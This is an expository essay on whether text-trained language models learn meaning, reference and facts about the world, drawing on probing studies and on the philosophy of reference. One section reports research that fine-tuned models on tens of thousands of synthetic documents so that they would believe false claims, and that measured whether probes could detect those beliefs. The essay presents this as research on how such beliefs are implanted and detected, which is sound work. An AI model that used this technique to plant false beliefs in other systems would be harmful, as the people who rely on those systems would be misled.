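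They trained two small networks from scratch, one built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and one built like RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens. They then trained probes to tell whether two new formulas had the same value. They also tested the networks without a probe, by checking whether each network gave a higher probability to T or F as the missing symbol in equations such as *formula* = (T ∧ _).

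To see how much transparency matters, they repeated the experiment with a version of the language in which (¬T) in certain positions reverses the meaning of T in a neighbouring part of the formula. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 50%.

| Network and test | Transparent language | Non-transparent language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 |
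| GPT-2 design, more flexible probe | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-2 design, missing symbol | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| RoBERTa design, simple probe | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa design, more flexible probe | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| RoBERTa design, missing symbol | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Both networks did worse without transparency, though the one with the GPT-2 design still did much better than chance. It averaged 82.5% over five probe runs, one of which stayed near 50%, so the typical run was better than the average. Bender and Koller had argued that no model trained only on form could do simple arithmetic. Both networks learned to evaluate formulas in the transparent language from strings alone, which is good evidence against that claim.

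But success depended on the training data. When the corpus contained only independently sampled equations, the simple probe on the model with the GPT-2 design scored 50.5%. Adding trivial equations, with the same formula on both sides, raised the score to 92.7%, and adding the reverse of every equation as well raised it to 98.8%. People rarely write sentences such as "Lisbon is Lisbon", so ordinary text doesn't systematically include trivial examples like these. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a small share of them would be enough.

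The experiment also illustrates how a network could know which expressions match without knowing what they stand for. If someone swapped T with F and ∧ with ∨ throughout the corpus, every equation would still hold. For example, (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), in which both sides are false, would become (F ∨ T) = (T ∧ T), in which both sides are true. The frequencies would also stay the same, because the generator used T as often as F and ∧ as often as ∨. So even a network that always chose the right symbol could not tell from the corpus whether T stands for truth or falsehood.

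### Yuri Gagarin and the first person in space

Wu and colleagues also tested whether two existing models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, represent the effect of opaque contexts in English. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, while "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. The test used only facts that the model could complete correctly.

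Probes scored 100% on such simple sentences, but they could do this just by spotting verbs such as "wants". The researchers therefore joined the clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". The probe now had to tell whether the wording had changed in the clause about speaking or the one about wanting. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. The GPT-2-XL probe correctly classified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5% of the others, because it answered "equivalent" for most pairs of both kinds.

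Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples didn't help either model, but with enough examples both reached nearly 100%. They might have learned how belief and desire affect names, or found a shortcut the researchers hadn't thought of. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so their failure before fine-tuning is weak evidence about whether text can teach this distinction.

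### What cooperative writers leave unsaid

The 2021 theorems assume that assertions are the only clue to meaning, but what people choose to write is also a clue. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this second clue to study entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true.

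In the simplest model, writers choose at random from the sentences they believe. Suppose half believe that Ana lives in Lisbon and half believe that she lives in Porto. Each writes two sentences, and the only sentences available are "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana lives in Portugal". Writers who believe she lives in Lisbon use each sentence half the time, and the others can only write "Ana lives in Portugal".

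The Lisbon sentence followed by the Portugal sentence has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and so does the Lisbon sentence written twice. By the theorem, living in Lisbon therefore entails living in Portugal. The Portugal sentence followed by the Lisbon sentence also has a probability of 1/8, but the Portugal sentence written twice has a probability of ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8, so living in Portugal doesn't entail living in Lisbon. A learner who knew only the probabilities of texts could therefore discover which sentence entails which. The entailment reflects where Lisbon is, or at least the fact that none of these writers thinks it is in another country.

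Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. For writers who follow a mathematical version of this rule, sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x*$) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*$)

Here p(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and $ marks the end of a text. The right side compares the probability of repeating *y* with that of stopping after it, and a repetition adds no information. If *y* adds just as little after *x*, then *x* must already imply *y*.

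The theorem assumes an *ideal* language model, one that has learned the exact probability of every text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that checking the equation by counting texts would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, if *x* and *y* have four words each. For ten words each, it would take about 10¹⁷, because each extra word multiplies the number needed by 21. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the equation also depends on how likely people are to write the same sentence twice in a row. People seldom do this, so training does little to make the model's estimate of that probability accurate.

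Another theorem in the same paper drops the assumptions about how people write. It shows that a relation such as entailment can be recovered from exact text probabilities if any two systems of meaning that differ in that relation would lead people to write at least slightly different texts. This condition is easy to accept, because what sentences mean surely affects which ones people write. But the proof gives no method for recovering the relation, and a computable one may not exist. The condition also allows two systems of meaning that agree on every entailment, such as the ordinary one and Putnam's swapped one, to lead people to write the same texts.

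### Writers who repeat themselves

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test for cooperative writers on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using four collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by comparing the logarithms of the two sides of the equation. The score picked out entailments better than chance, and models that predicted text better usually did better at this too.

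But the score worked in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Under the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, but in the models, entailed sentences were *more* likely continuations than others. The predicted direction worked better for pairs that depended on "and" and "or", and nobody has fully explained why those pairs differ.

To test whether people avoid redundancy, the researchers looked for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. After they removed mistakes by hand, these made up 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimated that perfectly cooperative writers would produce such sentences at most about 0.005% of the time. Of the examples they examined, 44% were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one repetition, a restaurant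 reviewer complained that his beer came with a lemon, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon.

One proposed explanation for why entailed sentences are likely continuations is that people often explain something and then state the conclusion. Errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible. The 2022 theorem's test can also mistake rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other for entailments, a weakness acknowledged in an erratum.

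These results are good evidence that models learn some of the relations between sentence meanings from text, but they don't confirm the theory of how to infer those relations. The researchers needed labelled examples to know which direction worked, and a learner that trusted the theory would usually have drawn the wrong conclusion. Even with good estimates of the probabilities, recovering meaning from text therefore depends heavily on knowing why people write what they write.

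### Models that make the same predictions

Two language models that agree on the probability of every next token in every context might still have completely different internal representations of Portugal. Mathematicians call a representation *identifiable* if the predictions determine it, either exactly or up to some limited kind of change.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study models that compute the probability of token *y* after context *x* as

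p(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

Standard next-token models have this form. *f*(*x*) is the final hidden state, *g*(*y*) is a list of output numbers for the token, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Comparing *y* with some fixed token *y*₀ gives

log [p(*y* | *x*) / p(*y*₀ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀))

If a second model makes identical predictions, the left side is the same for both models, so the right side is too. When hidden states contain *d* numbers, *d* suitable tokens give *d* equations, and solving them gives *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the second model's hidden state and *A* is a matrix that is the same for every context. Each model's hidden states are therefore a linear transformation of the other's.

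Roeder and colleagues published this result in 2021. It requires a *diversity condition*, meaning that the hidden states and the differences between output lists must each vary in all *d* dimensions. Otherwise the equations have no unique solution.

The result supports the use of linear probes. If a weighted sum of one model's hidden state gives a country's latitude, different weights will give the same latitude from the other model. Marconato and colleagues prove something similar for relations, such as the one between a musician and their instrument. Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions represent a relation linearly or none do, so the linear pattern depends on what a model predicts rather than on chance differences in training.

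However, the distances between a model's internal representations can change without affecting its predictions. Suppose a model stores each city's latitude and longitude as two numbers in its final hidden state. A second model could multiply the latitudes by 100 and divide the matching output weights by 100, and its predictions would be the same. Madrid is much closer to Lisbon than to New York in the first model, but closer to New York in the second, because Madrid and New York are at nearly the same latitude. This is a problem for methods that match words to pictures or places by distance, since two models could predict text equally well and still give different matches.

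Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models that violate the diversity condition or have hidden states of different sizes. The linear relation then holds only for the parts of the hidden states that affect predictions. The other parts could contain anything, including a detailed map that the model never uses.

No two real models make exactly the same predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) covers models whose predictions are nearly equal, but it too considers only the final hidden states. The earlier layers matter more for the maps and timelines that Gurnee and Tegmark, and also Modell, found in Llama-2.

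*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) claims the first general result on how far a model's predictions determine its hidden states at any layer. This depends on the later layers, which must not exaggerate small differences between those states too much or shrink large ones to almost nothing. If the later layers ignore the difference between Lisbon and Porto, for example, the predictions can't determine how far apart an earlier layer places them.

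## What can text not tell a model about the world?

Tolkien drew maps of Middle-earth and fitted his stories to them, so the way place names appear in his books reflects where he put the places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* used how often city names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* to predict the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. Similar methods recover rough maps of America from newspapers, but neither map shows whether the place is real.

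A model trained only on text can also lack information about things few people write down, changes since its training text ended, and how things look and feel. More text would help with some of these gaps, but others require contact with something outside text.

### Middle-earth and Mesopotamia

Fiction is worded differently from nonfiction. Novels are full of dialogue and of private thoughts that no reporter could know. In *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), researchers trained two versions of the language model BERT on 2 billion words each to see what difference fiction makes. Training on fiction improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles, but made other words, including proper names, harder to predict. This shows that fiction and nonfiction have different statistics, but it is only indirect evidence that a model can tell them apart.

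To judge whether a place is real, a model probably gets better clues from other texts than from a story set there. Encyclopedias call Mordor fictional, and nobody publishes trade figures for it. Portugal appears in the records of customs offices, airlines and football leagues, which have little reason to coordinate a false story about it.

Text contains enough clues for a model to tell famous real things from famous fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability it gave to "real". The average was 0.002 for 24 well-known fictional things, including Middle-earth, Mordor and the Shire, and 0.994 for real counterparts such as Mesopotamia, Patagonia and the Cotswolds.

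The model also gave "real" a probability of only 0.008 for invented names, such as the Ondari River and the Zarethian Accord of 1847. Its training text can't have identified these names as fictional, so the model apparently treats an unfamiliar name as a sign of fiction. That is a sensible guess when the only choices are "real" and "fictional", but it would misclassify a real village that nobody has written about.

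Language models can answer questions about a made-up concept as if it were real, even when they can identify it as made up. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models often identified paragraphs about made-up concepts when researchers asked them directly. They chose "the concept does not exist" much less often when it was an option in a multiple-choice question about such a paragraph.

Names in fiction are also easier to deal with than *empty names* that people use in earnest. Until 2012, some charts and online maps showed a Sandy Island between Australia and New Caledonia. That year, Australian scientists sailed to the spot and found open water. A model could not have used signs of fiction to detect the error, because the mapmakers believed the island existed. A model trained on text from 2011 would have been wrong for the same reason as people who trusted those maps. Later text corrects the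 mistake only because scientists checked the site in person.

Predicting the next word in a statement about a fictional place doesn't require determining whether the statement is true. "Minas Tirith is in Gondor" is true in Tolkien's story, but *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements of this kind as neither true nor false, because the places don't exist. "Gondor" is the correct next word under either interpretation.

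### Forty thousand documents about something false

Researchers can create the equivalent of Sandy Island on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a false claim and had a language model describe in detail a world where it was true. The model then wrote news articles, academic papers, textbooks and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims, ranging from plausible ones, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 (it actually joined), to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

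The models applied the false claims as well as repeating them. For example, researchers asked a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In tasks like these, the models usually answered as if the false claim were true. They also kept most of the claims when the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

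The least plausible claims were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text. This makes sense if a claim is weakened by conflict with the rest of the training text. The inverse square law appears in thousands of textbooks, whereas very little text conflicts with a claim about a country's decision on one application.

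Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and tested whether linear probes could distinguish them across all subjects. The probes identified most of the false claims. But they identified none of the invented events dated after the model's original training as false, and missed three of the five dated earlier. Style may explain some of their success, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

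Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of doubt inside Qwen3-8B. They put a false statement in the prompt, translated the hidden states just after it into words, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "wrong" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words after false statements and 0.007 after true ones. Models trained on documents about one false claim averaged 0.006 after that claim and 0.324 after other false claims. By this measure, signs of doubt were about as rare after the trained-in false claim as they were after true statements in the original model.

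As a side effect, the training made the models much more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real, perhaps because the training documents confidently described something else that was unfamiliar. Across 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, the average probability that invented things such as the Ondari River were real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For Mordor and the other famous fictions, it rose only to 0.063.

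This is good evidence that consistent text alone can make a model treat a plausible falsehood as fact. It doesn't show that an ordinary rumour would have the same effect, because in real text someone usually disputes a rumour, and few rumours appear in as many as 40,000 documents.

More text makes errors about what exists rarer, especially when the writers couldn't have copied each other, but it can't rule them out. Novelists could in principle have written all the same training text as fiction, and a model would learn the same things from it. Most people are in a similar position about Antarctica, which they know only from other people's reports, although they could go there to check.

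### The facts that few people write down

Text may contain little information about a real place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, asked GPT-4o for 41 kinds of statistics about cities and districts, and compared its errors with those of a baseline that gave every place the average value. GPT-4o's error was about a tenth of the baseline's for home values in 200 American cities, and about half the baseline's for fine-particle pollution in 749 European cities. Figures like these are easy to find online.

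GPT-4o beat the baseline on only 12 of the 41 tasks. It lost on all 13 that concerned districts within a city, such as the number of taxi trips or crimes in each neighbourhood. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model trained on text, beat the baseline on just two tasks. The maps that probes recovered from Llama-2 were also much worse within New York City than for the whole world.

Some of the failures may make the models look more ignorant than they are. GPT-4o's error for household carbon emissions in Japanese cities was five times the baseline's, which could happen if it knew roughly which cities emit more but gave its answers on the wrong scale. The comparison also doesn't count how much text exists about each place, so it supports the link between coverage and knowledge but doesn't measure it.

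A model can contain more information than its direct answers suggest. The researchers had GPT-4o score each district from 0 to 10 on qualities related to taxi trips, instead of asking it for the number of trips. They then fitted standard statistical models to predict the real numbers from these scores. This beat the baseline on all 41 tasks, though they tried several statistical models and reported the best result for each task. People rarely write about how many taxis stop in New York's Garment District at nine in the morning, but they write that it is full of businesses, and commuters arrive at businesses in the morning. The researchers still needed real trip counts from other districts to work out how the scores relate to taxi trips.

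Even for familiar subjects, text is a skewed sample of what happens, because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers already assume. This is called *reporting bias*. Suppose 1 sheep in 100 is black, and writers mention the colour of half the black sheep but only 1% of the white ones. Among 10,000 sheep in their stories, they will describe 50 as black and 99 as white. A model that estimated the proportion of black sheep by counting these descriptions would get about a third.

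Ten times as many stories would give the same answer more precisely. In general,

odds in the text = true odds × (how often writers mention black) / (how often they mention white)

Suppose one sheep in 100 is black, the rest are white, and writers mention a sheep's color 50 times as readily when it is black. The odds of black to white in their stories are then 1/99 × 50, or about 0.5. A learner who knew the figure of 50 could divide by it to recover the true odds. A learner can't get this number from the stories alone, but other kinds of writing can help. A breeder's register lists every animal, and a children's book may state that most sheep are white.

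A different kind of text can correct reporting bias, but more of the same kind can't. No text can supply a fact that nobody has recorded and nothing in writing implies. For example, finding out how many chairs are in a particular ministry's canteen today requires someone to count them.

### What day is it?

Even complete records go out of date. If heads of government stay in office for four years on average, a model used a year after its training text ends will be wrong about the leaders of a fifth to a quarter of countries, though probably right about nearly all national borders.

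Models can learn that their knowledge has an end date. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model about events after that date, it declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that it couldn't know. After fine-tuning on documents about the events, it declined about 20% of the time. Developers can therefore remove this limit by training a model on new text, and users can do so by putting the text in the prompt, at least until the world changes again.

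*Indexicals* such as "now" and "here" pose a different problem because their referents depend on who uses them, when and where. A model can learn from text that "now" stands for the time of speaking and "here" for the place, but it can't learn which time and place they will refer to in a future conversation.

In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), the philosopher John Perry describes an amnesiac lost in the Stanford University library. The man reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library. However much he reads, he won't know where he is until he can connect the description to the aisle he is standing in. He needs this knowledge to find the exit, though Carnap had dismissed knowledge of this sort as subjective.

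In a published transcript, Sutradhar and Roger asked a version of Qwen3-8B how old Apple was, using a prompt that falsely dated the company to 1995. The model reasoned, "If today is 2023, then 2023 minus 1995 equals 28." Alibaba released Qwen3-8B in 2025, so the model had assumed the wrong year.

The model's guess at the date was understandably too early. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last months before a model's training text stops are always thinly covered. A model that accounted for this and for the time between training and use could guess a later and more accurate date, though it would still be guessing.

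Text does contain good evidence about its own date. Feuerstein and colleagues used embeddings to put texts in chronological order, starting with American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and report that the order was fairly accurate. They distinguish the time a text is written from the time it is about. The two are the same in these speeches, but not in a history of the 1970s written in 2020. "Now" depends on the time of writing, which for a model answering a question is the moment it answers.

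"This office" works in a similar way, but it can also mean different kinds of thing: a room, an organisation or a post. In a letter that begins "This office regrets the delay", the letterhead may show that it means the tax authority in Porto. If forty branches send the same letter and someone cuts off the letterhead, the wording can't show which branch "this office" refers to.

No amount of training text can supply the referents of "now" and "here" in a particular conversation, but a short line in the prompt can, such as "It is 7 October 2026 and you are answering a user in Lisbon." That line is only as accurate as its source, which has to be a clock or a person who knows the date.

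### Colours, smells and movements

Text contains a surprising amount of information about colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models arrange colour words with a standard colour space, in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about how colours are related, mostly through language.

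The largest comparison across the senses is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). They asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales involved no particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a sense, such as smell or touch. The other five were about movement, such as how much people experience a flower by using their torso.

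The researchers also measured how well people agree with each other, so that they could judge the models fairly. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
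| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The text-only models did not reach this level on any scale for the senses or movement. GPT-4 did much better, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in that improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

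This suggests that images help, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training images. On the taste scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was 0.05 below. Photographs don't record taste. GPT-4 may have learned about it from recognising food in pictures, but it may also have learned more from text. The failure of the two text-only models, both from the early 2020s, is therefore weak evidence that text can't teach a model to give these ratings.

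The results for movement are open to the same doubt. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. The first would be another case of reporting bias, since few people bother to write that they bent their knees to sit down. Detailed physiotherapy manuals might then help, but they wouldn't if the knowledge depends on having a body.

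A model that perfectly rated how strongly people associate a flower with its smell would still not know what the flower smells like. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson raised the question of what such knowledge lacks. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and read every physical fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson took this to show that the physical facts leave something out. David Lewis replied that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new information.

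On either view, reading didn't give Mary what she gets from seeing red. The ability to recognise things matters most for the question of referents, because it would let her pick out a ripe tomato without checking its wavelength. More text can improve a model's knowledge of how colours are related and what people say about them. To recognise red, the model needs a sensor that responds to light, after which a few labelled examples may be enough.

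### Are institutions different?

A person can learn how Portugal's parliament passes a law without seeing it, because institutions consist largely of rules, records and agreements, most of them written down. Text may therefore seem to teach a model more about parliaments than about tomatoes, which have a characteristic smell.

Text helps make some facts true. Writing that a mountain is 2,000 metres high doesn't make it so, but a statute that gives a parliament 230 seats does, if the right people adopt it in the right way. John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), described such facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a five-euro note, for example, because of rules that people collectively accept. A model that has read the statute has read part of what makes the number of seats a fact, whereas a model that has read about a tomato has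 only a description of it.

But the condition about the right people matters, because a forged treaty can have the same wording as a real one. The real one is binding because governments signed it and still accept it. After training on unrelated false documents, Qwen3-8B became more likely to treat some invented things as real, including the Zarethian Accord. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, plausible invented events, such as a country withdrawing an application, were also harder to detect than false laws of physics. Institutions are easy to invent convincingly for the same reason that they are easy to describe. A false claim about gravity has to fit with the orbits of the planets, but few other facts would contradict a false claim that a parliament had 220 seats.

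Institutions can change much faster than physical features such as mountains. A vote can abolish a ministry in an afternoon, for example. An out-of-date model is therefore more likely to be wrong about a government than about the landscape, even if it was once more accurate about the government.

Official text has its own reporting bias because it describes the rules more often than what people do. A law may require a town to issue building permits within 30 days when everyone there knows it takes a year. An applicant would soon find this out, but a model would learn it only if enough applicants complained in writing. People who got their permits on time would have less reason to write.

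There is little direct evidence on the claim. If text served abstract things better in general, language models should agree with people more closely about abstract words than about concrete ones. Xu and colleagues found no credible evidence of this. Concreteness made no detectable difference overall, and on sensory ratings the models may have agreed with people slightly more about concrete words. But abstract words such as "justice" don't always name institutions, and rating how exciting a word sounds doesn't test whether a model knows facts about institutions, such as who can dismiss a judge. A fairer test would compare facts about institutions with physical facts that appear equally often in the training text, and check the model's answers against what is true on the day of the test.

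The city statistics suggest that whether a fact is published matters more than whether it is institutional or physical. GPT-4o did badly on neighbourhood-level crime reports and requests for city services, which are both institutional records. It did well on fine-particle pollution, a physical quantity that agencies measure and publish. Text does have an advantage for an institution's written rules, because the text is part of what makes them rules. But whether those rules are genuine, still in force and followed depends on what people do, and a model can learn that only from written accounts.

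## Do a model's words refer even if it cannot identify what they refer to?

A model that depends on written accounts can have outdated or false information about France, but its word "France" might still refer to the country. A photocopier has learned nothing about France, yet few people doubt that "France" on a photocopied newspaper page refers to France.

### A student who is wrong about Peano

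One traditional view is that names refer through descriptions. Speakers associate a name with a body of information, and the name refers to whatever fits that information best. "France" would refer to France because people associate the name with, for example, the country whose capital is Paris. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch traces this view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell.

A text-only model has plenty of descriptions of France, but Koch doubts that they would be enough on this view. The view requires knowledge, which he assumes models lack because it is a mental state. It also requires a way to tell which facts about France are part of the meaning of "France". Putnam's permutation argument raises another problem, since descriptions can fix a referent only if their own words already refer.

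The view also has trouble explaining how people's words refer, as Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example modelled on his. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article crediting Peano with the proof that arithmetic is incomplete. The proof was actually Kurt Gödel's, so the only substantive description Luke associates with Peano's name fits Gödel. If names referred through such descriptions, Luke's text message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be a true statement about Gödel, but most people would call it a false statement about Peano.

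Defenders of the description theory can look for better descriptions, such as "the person my source calls Peano". Kripke proposed a different account, the *causal-historical theory*. Someone first fixes a name's referent, either by naming a thing that is present, such as a baby, or by stipulating that the name refers to whatever fits a description. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. In Kripke's example, a speaker has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but would have trouble telling him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. The speaker still refers to Feynman because a chain of communication leads back to him.

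Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still makes a mistake if they call an elm a beech. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because of how other people, especially experts, use it. The view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind is called *semantic externalism*.

### Ants, a text message and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a contrast from Putnam. At a picnic, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A message from Luke arrives with the same words. Luke has said something false, but the ants haven't said anything. The difference is that Luke's word "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano.

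Now suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same sentence. The model received only strings, which don't by themselves determine what they refer to, but the people who wrote those strings used "Peano" to refer to Peano. The model can't inspect this history, but neither can Luke, who is wrong about which person his use of the name traces back to.

This is a good reply to the argument that a model's words can't refer because its data are only form. It doesn't prove that the words do refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that it does. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way. As evidence that it might, they note that chatbots use language much as people do.

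Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano, so sensory deprivation doesn't seem to rule out reference. The example is weaker evidence about models because Izzy has a human brain and apparently wants something.

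The coded-city experiment illustrates how a model's words could refer to something the model cannot identify. The researchers used a code for Ankara, and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul. If the code inherited its referent from the people who wrote the examples, the model's answers were false statements about Ankara.

### Must a model intend to use a name as others do?

Kripke also required people who pick up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and so uses the name for the aardvark even though they picked it up from a chain that leads to the emperor. If models have no intentions, the chain might end at the training text.

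In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what words mean depends on the speaker's intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. They argue that all words need intentions of this kind, since any string has countless possible interpretations. They say the intentions can be implicit, as a child's are, but think models lack even these because training only rewards predicting tokens.

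Part of their case rests on the mistaken claim that a model encodes "bat" identically whether it means the animal or the equipment. This is true only of the embedding a Transformer starts with. Its later hidden states depend on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research in which BERT's hidden states for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. They add that the rest of the output can also show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. A model therefore has something that separates a word's senses, whether or not it counts as an intention.

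Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the clusters are also open to countless interpretations. But so is the activity of Sita's neurons, and they don't conclude that her words are meaningless.

Koch points out that Kripke's condition might require an intention to use the name as others do, or only the absence of an intention to use it differently. The aardvark's owner fails the condition on either reading. A model without intentions meets it on the second, while the ants' trail still fails to refer because no chain connects it to Peano. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and argues that the names they produce refer anyway.

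Other philosophers accept some of this conclusion without accepting the argument for it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true or false. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the Kripkean account against it.

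### Do words refer, or only people?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They take the *internalist* view that meaning depends on what happens in a speaker's or hearer's mind. They first object that causal histories can explain reference only for a narrow class of words, such as names and terms for natural kinds like water. It is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" leads back to, or where "here" is when a model writes it. This objection fairly limits the argument's scope, but the argument still applies to names like "France".

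A further objection would affect "France" too. Baggio and Murphy hold that nothing can be both concrete and abstract. But a journalist can write that France has a long coastline and abstained in a vote, and it isn't obvious what single object fits both descriptions. This is a difficulty for theories of reference, but it is no worse for a model than for the journalist.

Baggio and Murphy's main claim is that words don't refer at all. People use words to refer, and a text only prompts a reader's mind to build an interpretation. Luke's message and the ants' trail give the reader the same data, and we treat them differently because we suspect Luke meant something. Baggio and Murphy ask whether a model trained on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences would have any philosophical significance, and they consider the answer obvious. But this example seems to help their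 opponents. If that model wrote the same sentences as one trained on Wikipedia, and only the Wikipedia model's sentences seemed to be about Peano, the history of the training data would be the natural explanation.

Baggio and Murphy also argue that denying any connection between a model's text and the world would make it harder to hold AI-written text to a standard of truth. "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under an interpretation that some reader chose to give it. They suggest that the text is *about* Peano even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. It is unclear how much this differs from inherited reference, since in both cases the connection comes from human language.

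### What makes an internal state correct or mistaken?

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a history of use. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises their two conditions. A model's internal states must carry information about the world through causal relations, and the process that shaped the model must have selected those states because they carry it. The second condition gives the states a function, much as the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise. A state with a function can fail to perform it, so representing France wrongly differs from not representing it at all.

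Next-token prediction doesn't obviously supply the right function, because it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. Before 2012, when Sandy Island was found not to exist, a model would have scored better by predicting text that said it did. Human feedback can add a standard of truth.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that models trained without human feedback also produce text that seems meaningful. But the two sides are partly answering different questions, because Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions apply to internal states, while Lederman and Mahowald ask about the words a model produces. "France" in a model's output could refer to France because of the word's public history, even if nothing inside the model had the function of tracking France.

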